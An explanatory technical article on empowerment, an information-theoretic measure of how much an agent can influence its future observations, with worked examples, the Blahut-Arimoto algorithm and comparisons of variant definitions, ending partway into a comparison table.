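# Empowerment: measuring an agent's influence over its future, and estimating other agents' options

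## What empowerment is meant to capture

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could influence what it will later observe. An agent is anything that acts and senses, such as an animal, a robot, a program or a person. Empowerment is zero when the agent's actions make no difference that it can perceive, and it rises with the variety of futures the agent can reliably bring about. *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, proposed the measure as a general-purpose goal for agents that have not been given one. Engineers have since used it as a reward for learning machines, and some researchers now want a machine to compute it for somebody else, such as a person it assists. The technical term is narrower than the everyday word, since legal rights, confidence and social standing count only to the extent that they change which actions lead to which observations.

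### The loop of acting and observing

A small cleaning robot works in a corridor three cells long, with a wall at each end. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the cell it occupies. Its *observation* is what its sensors report, which can contain less information than the state. For example, a bump sensor reads "wall" in both end cells and "clear" in the middle one, so this reading doesn't distinguish the left end from the right. At each time step the robot takes an *action*, which is to go left, go right or stay. Its wheels sometimes slip, so going right from the middle cell succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in place with probability 0.1. These are *transition probabilities*. The transition probabilities for every state and action completely describe how the robot's actions change its state.

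A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, such as "go right when the sensor reads clear, otherwise stay." A *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each step, such as 1 for every step a robot spends on a charger in the right-hand cell and 0 for every other step. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

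### Rewards that come from the agent's own situation

Designing the reward is often the hard part of reinforcement learning. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) illustrates this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player moves between rooms collecting keys and torches, and the score changes only when the player finds an object or reaches an exit. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from. Designers can add smaller rewards along the way, but this often causes unexpected behaviour and usually requires expert knowledge of the task. For example, to reward a robot for each step nearer its destination, the designer must know the shortest path, which means having already solved the navigation problem.

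An *intrinsic* reward avoids this by depending on the agent's own situation or experience instead of on a task. Aubret and colleagues compare two students doing the same mathematics homework, one for the grade and the other because it is interesting. A machine needs a definition of "interesting" that doesn't depend on what its observations mean, because a designer who supplied those meanings would again be writing rewards by hand.

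Most such definitions reward some form of exploration, such as reaching unfamiliar states, being surprised, or improving predictions. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a review of the measure's first years, describes an early version of artificial curiosity that steers an agent away from both what is fully predictable and what is too random to predict. A drive for influence is different. A light switch that an agent has used for years offers no surprise and nothing left to learn, but it gives the agent as much influence over the lighting as it did on the first day. A screen full of static stays unpredictable, but an agent that cannot alter it gains no influence from it.

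Seeking novelty and seeking influence can therefore lead to opposite choices. An agent that seeks novelty has a reason to enter an unexplored cellar whose door locks from outside, while one that seeks influence has a reason to stay in a familiar workshop full of tools. Salge and colleagues accept this consequence, since they did not design empowerment for exploration, and an agent with plenty of influence can satisfy the drive while knowing little about its surroundings. They present empowerment as a complement to curiosity, useful for identifying good places to be once the agent knows how its immediate surroundings respond.

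### Bits, from a coin to a channel

Measuring influence still requires a unit. Klyubin and his co-authors took theirs from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication lines. It measures signals without regard to their meaning. Three of its quantities matter here.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that one yes-or-no answer removes. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X and p(x) is the probability of each.

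*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone flips a fair coin that a listener can't see, and a friend reports the result correctly nine times in ten. The listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and has 0.47 bits left after the report, so the report carried 0.53 bits about the coin. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Random reports would carry no information, but reports that were always wrong would carry the full bit, because the listener could reverse them.

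Suppose the first person now chooses how to place the coin, as a signal to the listener, with the same friend in between. Someone who always places heads sends no information, because the listener already knows the answer. Placing heads nine times in ten sends 0.21 bits, and placing heads and tails equally often sends 0.53 bits, the most possible. This maximum is the *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output over all input distributions p(x), written C = max I(X;Y). The channel is whatever turns input into output, in this case the friend's eyesight, and its capacity is 0.53 bits regardless of how a particular sender uses it.

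Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish cause from effect. Klyubin and colleagues point out that channel capacity does have a direction, because it assumes that someone fully controls the input. Empowerment treats the world as a channel from the agent's actions to its own later observations. Because capacity takes the best case over all inputs, empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest picturing the agent without its controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, the body in its surroundings.

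The corridor robot's empowerment depends heavily on its sensor. If its wheels never slip and it senses its exact position, it can produce three different readings in one step from the middle cell but only two from either end, so it is more empowered in the middle. If only the sensor changes, to the bump sensor, the robot can produce two readings from any cell, and the middle no longer has an advantage.

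### The biological argument

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function, a score for how good each situation is, for every system and task. Living things manage without a designer, and the 2005 papers by Klyubin and colleagues start from the question of how. One familiar mechanism is homeostasis, in which an organism keeps its temperature, sugar and toxin levels within bounds and so gets an immediate signal about which way to go. The mechanism is general, but the variables it regulates evolved and differ between groups of organisms.

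Natural selection gives an animal little feedback, because one wrong action can kill it before it learns anything from the mistake. Populations can't make up for this with numbers, since they are often very small compared with the range of behaviours they might try. Klyubin and colleagues therefore conjectured that there is a utility function that is both *local* and *universal*. Local means that an organism can compute it from its near surroundings, without a long history or knowledge of the whole world. Universal means that the same definition applies to every species, although the values depend on the particular body and habitat. An animal guided by such a function would get feedback well before its life was at stake, and evolution would have a smoother fitness landscape to search.

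Empowerment is meant to capture a feature shared by many things that organisms seem to pursue, which is that they leave the agent with more it could do. More sugar lets a bacterium survive longer and reach more places, higher rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money buys a person a wider range of activities. Players of the board game Othello similarly learned to value mobility, the number of legal moves open to them, as a rough guide to who is ahead. Salge and colleagues add the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, and they can say so with no bottle in sight and without imagining their whole lives with and without one.

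The examples are persuasive, but the researchers chose them because they fit. They drew the advice to keep one's options open, everything else being equal. That qualification is in the title of the second 2005 paper, and it limits the claim to saying that influence is worth having only when no more pressing need decides the matter.

Counting available moves, as in Othello, does not quite work as a general measure, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* gives the extreme case of an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to one perceived outcome, which leaves it with no control. An agent that can reliably force the world into two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from. Channel capacity handles both complications because it discounts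 duplicate and unreliable actions.

Measuring empowerment requires deciding what counts as a different result. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page showing but feels different to the reader. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent itself perceives, an approach they borrowed from the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals see the world in terms of what they can perceive and do there. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

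This choice ties sensors to actions, which leads to predictions about bodies. If eyes take resources to maintain and an animal lives in total darkness, selection for empowerment removes the eyes. If the animal can also produce a flash that its eyes detect, selection keeps both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing helps the animal. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is the clearest early sign that empowerment measures an agent's influence regardless of what the influence is for.

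In one simulation, a source at the centre of a grid gives off a signal that weakens with distance, and an agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. Its sensor has up to 20 sampling points arranged around the body and reports which one picks up the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the layouts and kept those with the highest empowerment four steps ahead, minus a tiny penalty per point. For agents starting at the source, the best sensors registered roughly how far and in which direction the agent had moved. Empowerment reached 4.32 bits, which is log₂ 20, so the agent could produce any of the 20 readings at will. For agents starting 20 cells out along both axes, four steps change little, and the best sensors registered only the bearing to the source. Empowerment was 2.81 bits, equivalent to about seven distinguishable readings.

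The sensors thus came to suit their locations without anyone specifying what they were for. This is a real result about the measure but only weak evidence about biology, because the experimenters selected for empowerment. As a fairer test, Salge and colleagues propose evolving organisms for some other objective and checking whether their empowerment still rises. They also distinguish three claims that the early papers conflated: that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, that evolution tends to increase it, and that it can motivate artificial agents without a task. They think the work up to 2013 established none of these. The third claim does not depend on the other two, so a robot designer can use the measure even if the claims about organisms and evolution turn out to be false.

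An agent may be unable to estimate its empowerment outside a toy world, because capacity depends on every course of action open to the agent, and it will have tried few of them. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent relying on its own world model, a learned predictor of what follows from each action in each state, obtains only an approximation, which a poor model will skew. Klyubin and colleagues expected that an outsider could also compute an agent's empowerment. This is easy for simulated creatures, because the experimenter has written every sensor and action into the program. An outsider looking at a person has to infer the sensors and actions, and may, like the neurosurgeon, credit the person with influence they have never noticed.

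## The definition, and empowerment computed by hand

Influence can take several steps to show, so the definition begins by fixing a *horizon*, the number of steps ahead at which to measure it. With a horizon of n steps, the agent starts in a known state, commits to a whole sequence of n actions, carries them out without consulting its sensor, and takes one reading at the end. The sequence is the channel's input and the final reading is its output. Klyubin and colleagues defined the *n-step empowerment* of the starting state as the capacity of this channel:

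E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; O | s)

Here s is the starting state, Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, and O is the observation that follows the last of them. The maximum is taken over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity "potential empowerment" to separate it from versions that drop the maximum. Other versions let the agent react to what it sees along the way.

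The mutual information inside the formula is a difference between two entropies:

I(Aⁿ; O | s) = H(O | s) − H(O | Aⁿ, s)

The first term is the diversity of outcomes. The second is their unpredictability, meaning the uncertainty that remains once the agent's chosen sequence is known. Empowerment therefore counts only the variety that results from the agent's own choices.

The formula puts two upper limits on empowerment. Empowerment cannot exceed log₂ of the number of action sequences, so an agent with five actions is limited to 2.32 bits per step in the sequence. It also cannot exceed log₂ of the number of possible sensor readings. An agent that can sense only whether a light is on or off never has more than 1 bit of empowerment, however many actions it can take.

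### Counting cells on a grid

An agent in a large walled grid can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is. Its moves never fail, and its sensor reports the exact cell. From the middle, it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall and have the same effect as staying, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With two steps, it can reach 13 cells from the middle and 6 from the corner, which gives 3.70 and 2.58 bits.

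Counting works here because the world is deterministic. Each sequence leads to exactly one cell, so the unpredictability term is zero and only the diversity term remains. Entropy is greatest when all the reachable cells are equally likely, and then equals log₂ of their number. The agent can always arrange this by giving each cell the same probability and dividing it among the sequences that lead there. The 2013 review by Salge and colleagues derives in this way that empowerment in a discrete, deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about.

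Giving every *sequence* the same probability does not maximize the mutual information. Two steps from the middle allow 25 sequences but only 13 destinations. Five sequences end where the agent began, because it either stayed twice or stepped out and back, while only one ends two cells to the north. With equal probabilities, the agent ends in the starting cell too often, and the mutual information is 3.54 bits. To reach the maximum of 3.70 bits, each destination must have probability 1/13.

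Klyubin and his co-authors calculated that the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps on a grid without walls. It can reach 61 cells in five steps (5.93 bits) and 221 in ten (7.79 bits). Doubling the horizon almost quadruples the number of cells but adds less than 2 bits.

### Noise, and a random teleporter

Suppose an agent has two buttons, one for a red light and one for a green light, and faulty wiring swaps the colours 10% of the time. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit of diversity minus 0.47 bits of unpredictability, or 0.53 bits. This is the same calculation as for the friend who misreported a coin flip one time in ten.

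A fraction of a bit can be interpreted in two ways. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that any capacity describes repeated use. If the agent could press the buttons many times and use an error-correcting code, it could send about 0.53 bits per press. On a single press, it faces a 10% risk of the wrong colour. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, interpret empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of outcomes. The faulty buttons give the agent about 1.44 effective outcomes, compared with 2 for reliable ones.

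The gap between what an agent can reach and what it can control is widest for a random teleporter, a cell from which every action sends the agent to one of 100 cells, all equally likely. Empowerment there is zero, even though a count of reachable cells would rank it as the best place on the grid. The diversity of outcomes is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, but knowing the action doesn't help predict the destination, so the unpredictability is also 6.64 bits and the difference is zero. A dead agent also has zero empowerment if, as Klyubin and colleagues suggested, death is treated as a state in which all actions have the same effect. Under this treatment, a predator lowers the empowerment of the places where it can strike.

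An action with a random outcome can increase an agent's empowerment, but not by much. In the middle of the noise-free grid, the agent can reach five cells and has 2.32 bits of empowerment. Adding a sixth action that teleports it to a random one of 100 cells, including those five, raises the number of reachable cells to 100 but empowerment to only 2.52 bits. This is because teleporting is a single extra choice, whose result the agent can usually tell apart from those of the other five. If the agent could pick its destination, its empowerment would be 6.64 bits.

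### Finding the maximum step by step

With noise, the best probabilities are no longer obvious. The standard way to find them is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972 and computes the capacity of any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs. It begins with a guess and improves it in rounds:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability. Other starting points also work, provided that none of the probabilities is zero.
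2. Work out how likely each observation is overall, p(o), under the current probabilities.
3. Score each sequence by how much its own outcomes stand out from that overall picture: d(a) = Σ p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a) / p(o)], summed over the observations.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average score, Σ p(a) d(a), stops changing. This average is the estimate of empowerment.

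The corridor robot with slipping wheels is simple enough to work by hand. It starts in the left-hand cell and senses its exact position. Going left and staying both leave it there, while going right moves it to the middle cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place. If it chooses each action with probability one third, it ends in the left-hand cell 70% of the time and in the middle cell 30% of the time. Staying and going left each score log₂ (1/0.7) = 0.51 bits. Going right scores 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.7) = 1.15 bits, which is higher because its usual outcome is rarer. The average over the three actions is 0.72 bits.

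Step 4 then raises the probability of going right from 0.33 to 0.44, and the second round gives an estimate of 0.76 bits. Further rounds barely change the estimate. The probability of going right settles at 0.46, slightly below half because that action is less reliable than the alternatives. All three actions then have the same score, so shifting probability between them cannot increase the estimate. The robot can reach two cells, which would give it 1 bit of empowerment if it never slipped, so slipping reduces its empowerment by about a quarter of a bit.

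An example from Jung and colleagues shows how much maximizing over action probabilities matters. An agent has 100 actions, and 99 of them lead to the same result. If the agent chooses all actions with equal probability, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, as if the agent had almost no influence. Blahut-Arimoto finds the maximum in one round. The shared result has an overall probability of 0.99 and the other result 0.01, so step 4 multiplies the odd action's probability by 100 and leaves the others almost unchanged. Each result then has a probability of one half, and empowerment is 1 bit.

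Their three-state example shows something similar for longer horizons. One state is a dead end that the agent can never leave. In another, the two actions have different results, so the state's one-step empowerment is 1 bit. At five steps there are 32 action sequences, many of which end in the dead end. Giving every sequence equal probability now yields 0.19 bits for that second state, while the maximum over all probability distributions is still 1 bit. Without the maximum, an agent would seem to lose influence merely because many of its possible sequences lead to the dead end.

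Jung and colleagues also computed empowerment for a larger case, a standard test problem in which a taxi on a 5×5 grid picks up a passenger and delivers them. The taxi moves at random 20% of the time, and the calculation looked three steps ahead. Empowerment was high in the centre of the grid and low in the corners. It also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, around the destination, because the actions "pick up" and "drop off" change something only in those places. These peaks matched the subgoals of the delivery task even though the calculation used no reward, partly because the problem's designers had included the two actions specifically for that task.

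### Why long horizons are expensive

The algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for every action sequence, and each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. Five actions give 25 sequences for two steps, 3,125 for five and 9,765,625 for ten. In a deterministic world, a program can avoid listing the sequences by working outward from the starting cell and marking each cell it reaches. With noise, marking cells isn't enough, because the calculation also depends on how the outcomes of different sequences overlap.

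This becomes a problem even at short horizons. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, placed an agent with five actions on a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. They listed all 3,125 five-step sequences and ran Blahut-Arimoto separately for every combination of the agent's position, its energy and its beliefs about the food. Each run converged in about 50 iterations. The food sources are eight moves apart, so an agent at one cannot take the other into account with a five-step horizon. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not attempt ten steps because of the computation required.

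The methods compared with empowerment do not have this difficulty, because they compute the long-run value of a state from the values of the states next to it. Looking further ahead takes only a few more passes over the grid. Empowerment can't be computed this way, because neighbouring states share many of the same futures, and adding up their values would count the same outcome more than once.

For continuous states, such as the angle of a joint, Jung and colleagues' version of the algorithm compares every action sequence with every other one. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences, so with five actions, each extra step multiplies it by 25. Work on larger problems therefore relies on estimates from samples.

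### What the sensor reports

Klyubin and colleagues tested the effect of the sensor by putting a box on their open grid and computing five-step empowerment around it. When the agent can push the box and see its position, empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close by. The agent can still reach only 61 cells, but it can arrive at the same cell with the box in different places, which makes up to about 220 distinguishable outcomes. If the sensor leaves out the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box.

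A fixed box blocks the agent's movement, so an agent close to it can reach as few as 58 cells. The agent's empowerment is then the same whether or not it sees the box, because a sensor for something the agent cannot change adds nothing to its empowerment.

An agent's empowerment also depends on how well it knows its starting state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, give the example of an agent on an endless grid with four reliable moves and a sensor that reports its coordinates. If the agent knows its starting point, the four moves lead to four predictable readings, and its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it started, it cannot predict the reading for any move, and its empowerment is zero. Better knowledge of the starting state can raise empowerment but never lower it, so an outsider with a full view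 of the world can compute a higher value than the agent can.

Averaging over starting states also makes the measure useless for choosing where to go. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on measures of this kind, distinguishes *context-free* empowerment, a single value for the agent in general, from *context-dependent* empowerment, which has a value for each state of the environment and so lets an agent compare them.

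Empowerment also depends on the resolution of the agent's sensor. In a continuous, noise-free world, two slightly different pushes lead to slightly different positions. A perfect sensor would distinguish all these positions, so every state would have the maximum empowerment. Jung and colleagues therefore added a little artificial noise to their simulations, which amounts to limiting the precision of the agent's sensor. In an earlier study of a pole hinged to a moving cart, Klyubin and colleagues divided the pole's angle into 101 bins and treated all angles within a bin as the same outcome.

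The designer has to make these choices, and they affect the empowerment value. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the choice in the definition, as a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Empowerment measures mobility if the sensor is limited to location, and would measure control over the box if the sensor were limited to the box. A designer can therefore introduce a goal through the sensor, even though the formula contains none.

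### How far ahead to look

Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a 10×10 maze at four horizons. The moves were reliable and the sensor reported the exact cell, so each value is again the logarithm of the number of cells the agent could reach.

| Horizon (steps) | Action sequences | Lowest value in the maze (bits) | Highest value in the maze (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
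| 2 | 25 | 1.58 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3.46 | 5.52 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 4.50 | 6.41 |

One-step empowerment depends only on the walls around the agent's own cell. An agent locked in a tiny room can therefore score as high as one in an open field if no wall touches its cell. At ten steps, the values reflect more of the maze's overall layout, and cells with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to all the others. Salge and colleagues caution in their 2013 review that this cannot hold in general, because the world may change completely just beyond the horizon. On the grid with the pushable box, for instance, an agent more than five steps from the box gets the same value as if there were no box.

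A very long horizon has the opposite defect. With 100 steps the agent could get from any cell of the maze to any other, so every cell would have the same score, log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. An overly detailed sensor can also make all the scores equal. If the agent's reading included a record of all its past actions, every action sequence would produce a different reading, whichever cell the agent started from. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that knows everything and can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another. The useful horizons lie between very short and very long, and the definition gives no rule for finding them.

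A longer horizon can lower empowerment. An agent that can reliably stay put loses nothing from the extra steps, since it can reach a state early and wait there. The agent in Jung and colleagues' three-state example cannot reliably stay put. From one of its states, empowerment rises from 0.77 bits at one step to 1.12 at two, then falls to 1.01 at five, because noise and the dead end have more steps in which to affect where the agent ends up.

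### The best distribution is not a plan

Blahut-Arimoto produces a set of action probabilities along with the empowerment value. These probabilities describe how an agent would act if it wanted its final reading to carry as much information as possible about its choices, and they are not instructions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximising distribution a device for scoring the state and say that it does not model what the person in that state will do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* calls it the "probing policy".

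An agent that seeks empowerment uses only the empowerment value, not the action distribution that maximises it. It calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to and heads for the highest. The corner of the grid has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, and the cells beside it, from which the agent can reach four cells, have 2 bits, so the agent always leaves the corner. If it followed the maximising distribution for one step instead, it would stay in the corner a third of the time, because that distribution gives a probability of one third to staying and one third to a step along each wall.

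## Different quantities that share the name

Researchers have since changed the definition in many ways, but mostly still call the quantity empowerment. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) wrote that nobody knew how the versions relate to one another. Much of the variety comes from whether the agent may react to what it sees before the horizon ends, and whether the quantity measures the most influence the agent could have or the influence it has through what it actually does.

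A small example shows how the versions differ. In the first step, an agent enters a lift that takes it to the left room or the right room with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, it presses either a red button or a blue button in that room. In the left room, red turns a lamp on and blue turns it off. In the right room, red turns the lamp off and blue turns it on. The agent can see which room it is in, and the outcome is whether the lamp ends up on or off.

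The original definition, E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; O | s), gives the agent in the lift zero empowerment. The definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent acts without consulting a sensor along the way. It must pick a button before it knows the room, so either choice leaves the lamp on half the time. But an agent that looks around before pressing can choose whether the lamp is on or off, which is 1 bit of control.

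Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) give a larger example of the same problem in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. A narrow corridor opens onto a square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. Only left and right work on one colour, and only up and down on the other. Any other action sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Valid moves also fail some of the time, so an agent following a fixed sequence of actions soon loses track of which colour it is on. Open-loop empowerment inside the square is therefore low, and it falls as the horizon grows from one step to six. An agent guided by it stays in the corridor, even though an agent that observes its position can cross the square safely.

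### Letting the agent react

*Closed-loop* empowerment lets each action depend on what the agent has seen so far. Ordinary mutual information no longer measures influence, because information also flows from the world into the actions. Suppose the agent always turns on the lamp by pressing the red button in the left room and the blue button in the right. The button it presses reveals which room it is in, so its actions and observations share 1 bit. None of that bit is influence, because the agent didn't choose the room and the lamp comes on every time.

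*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, leaves out this reverse flow:

I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ) = Σ I(Aⁱ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹)

The sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n. Aⁱ stands for the first i actions, Oᵢ for the observation that follows them, and Oⁱ⁻¹ for all earlier observations. Each term measures the information that the actions so far provide about the new observation, beyond what the earlier observations provide. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2011) redefined empowerment as the maximum of this sum over all policies, including those that react to observations. In the lift example, the first term is zero because no action affects the room. The second term reaches 1 bit if the agent looks at the room and then chooses a button by tossing a coin. The sum is zero for the agent that always turns the lamp on.

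The two flows always add up to the ordinary mutual information. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend this result to actions and observations from different stretches of time. They call an agent's capacity to let its observations shape its actions *plasticity*, and show that it equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. They also prove that an agent's own empowerment and plasticity can be in tension, so a designer may have to trade some of one for more of the other.

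Capdepuy's directed-information version also differs from the original by including every observation along the way. From the middle of the noise-free grid, an agent can reach 13 cells in two steps, by 25 routes. Open-loop empowerment depends only on the destinations and is 3.70 bits, while Capdepuy's version distinguishes the routes and is 4.64 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use Capdepuy's version to score a person's situation because it gives the highest estimate of the person's influence.

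Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, keep the final reading as the only outcome. Their formula for a horizon of n steps is

E(s) = max I(Sₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, Aⁿ | s)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the sensor readings, and the maximum is again over policies that may react. The main test is a grid in which a three-step bridge over water joins a narrow strip to a large open area. Wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and falling in the water is fatal. Many fixed action sequences end in the water, so open-loop empowerment dips in the middle of the bridge, and an agent that moves towards higher values never crosses. Process empowerment rises steadily from the strip to the open area. The two measures are equal without wind, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger.

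Process empowerment can be positive even when the agent has no influence. Suppose someone disconnects the buttons and wires the lamp to come on whenever the lift stops at the left room. Open-loop empowerment and directed information are then both zero, but process empowerment is still 1 bit, because the room the agent saw predicts the lamp. Tiomkin and his co-authors acknowledge that their measure includes randomness from the world. They chose it because they could extend the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute it, and they have no comparable algorithm for a version that isolates the agent's contribution. Some of the extra empowerment they found on the bridge may therefore come from the wind.

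### Choosing among skills

Gregor and his co-authors close the loop differently, by letting the agent choose among *skills*. A skill is a behaviour lasting several steps, such as "go to the far corner, correcting for slips on the way". The agent draws a label Z, follows the behaviour that the label selects, and stops in some final state S_f. *Skill empowerment* is

E(s) = max I(Z; S_f | s) = max [H(Z | s) − H(Z | S_f, s)]

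The maximum is over the behaviours and over how often the agent chooses each one. The second form suggests that two skills count as different to the extent that an observer who sees only the final state can tell which one the agent was following. In the lift, the two skills "lamp on" and "lamp off" are fully distinguishable, so the value is again 1 bit.

In practice, the designer fixes the number of labels. Gregor and colleagues gave an agent 30 labels in a grid world where a random push followed one move in five. With training, the agent learned skills that ended in different places. Thirty labels can carry at most log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits, however large the grid is.

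Skill empowerment also depends on what the agent has learned. Gregor and colleagues say that the relevant set contains the skills the agent knows how to use, since a possibility is useless to an agent that cannot learn to exploit it. For the same reason, they think an agent should head for states where it expects the most control after further learning, even if its present skills give it more control elsewhere. The original definition does not depend on learning, because its maximum also covers action sequences the agent has never tried.

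### What the missing maximum costs

*Effective empowerment* drops the maximum altogether. It is the mutual information under the behaviour the agent actually has:

E(π, s) = I^π(Z; S₊ | s)

The superscript π is the agent's current set of skills, usually with every label equally likely. The outcome S₊ is the state at a random future time rather than at a fixed horizon. The probability of looking t steps ahead is (1 − γ)γᵗ, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Nearer times are more likely than distant ones, and with γ = 0.9 the average is nine steps ahead.

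In the lift example, an agent whose two skills are "lamp on" and "lamp off" has 0.81 bits of effective empowerment at this discount. In 19% of cases, the random time falls before the agent has pressed anything, and the state then carries no information about its choice. If both labels select "lamp on", effective empowerment is zero, even though the lift, the rooms and the buttons are the same.

The simplest form of effective empowerment uses a single action in place of a skill, I^π(A; S′ | s), where S′ is the next state. Its value depends on the agent's habits. In the three-cell corridor, a robot in the middle cell with reliable wheels and an exact position sensor has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment in the original sense. Its effective empowerment is also 1.58 bits if it chooses its three actions equally often. This falls to 0.57 bits if it goes right nine times in ten and splits the remaining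 tenth equally between the other two actions, and to zero if it always goes right.

A robot that always takes the same action has zero effective empowerment, like the person who always places the coin heads up, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the input and a fixed action has zero entropy. Effective empowerment can also rank places wrongly. A robot in an end cell that tosses a coin to choose between staying and moving inward has 1 bit, more than the robot in the middle whose action is fixed, even though the robot in the end cell has fewer cells to choose from.

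Effective empowerment therefore depends on both what an agent could do and what it does, so a low value may mean either that the agent has few options or that it has already decided what to do. This ambiguity is worst for competent agents, because agents that know what they want tend to behave predictably. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe pursuing a goal and maximising directed information as opposites, since maximising directed information requires randomness that good pursuit of a goal avoids. A commuter who takes the same train every morning generates no information by boarding it, whether or not there are other trains to take.

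The difference also matters when an agent uses the measure as a goal. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues describe a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent rewarded for being in states where the maximum is high climbs to the summit, where many routes are open, and stays there. An agent that maximises effective empowerment from the summit learns a set of routes and walks down them. In doing so it exercises control, but it ends up at the bottom, where it can reach fewer places.

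Researchers use effective empowerment mainly because they can compute it from examples of one behaviour, whereas the maximum requires a search over every possible behaviour. It is also a lower bound on the maximum over skills. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, warn that the bound can be very weak if the behaviour had another aim, such as reaching goals. They therefore train the skills to increase effective empowerment and use the result as an estimate of the maximum. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, do something similar with two policies. One learns skills, which show how much control each state offers, and the other moves toward the states that score highest.

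Effective empowerment's dependence on behaviour can be an advantage for machines that assist people. *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defends the measure because it helps people reach the states they want, rather than every state they could conceivably reach. If a person never uses the cellar, an assistant that keeps clearing the cellar stairs does not increase that person's effective empowerment. The drawback is that the measure also gives no value to a fire exit that nobody has ever used.

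*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) greatly simplifies empowerment by using the predictability of a person's text as a stand-in. Its assistant completes the text wherever a language model finds the continuation predictable. This is justified by the entropy limit, which implies that writing predictable text can give the person little effective empowerment. The approach is reasonable for routine code. But when a program asks for confirmation before deleting a folder, the person's "yes" may be just as predictable, and their ability to type "no" still matters.

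### Which version bounds which

Several of these quantities can be ordered by size if they share a horizon and treat the final reading as a complete description of the final state. Every fixed script of actions is also a skill, so skill empowerment is at least as large as open-loop empowerment, given enough labels. A label can affect the world only through the agent's actions, so skill empowerment cannot exceed the directed-information version. It also cannot exceed process empowerment. Effective empowerment for a given set of skills is at most skill empowerment, and equals it only when the skills are the best possible.

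Directed information can be larger than process empowerment, as with the 25 routes on the grid, or smaller, as with the disconnected buttons. In a world without noise, open-loop, skill and process empowerment are equal.

| Version | Input | Outcome | Question it answers | Value in the lift (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
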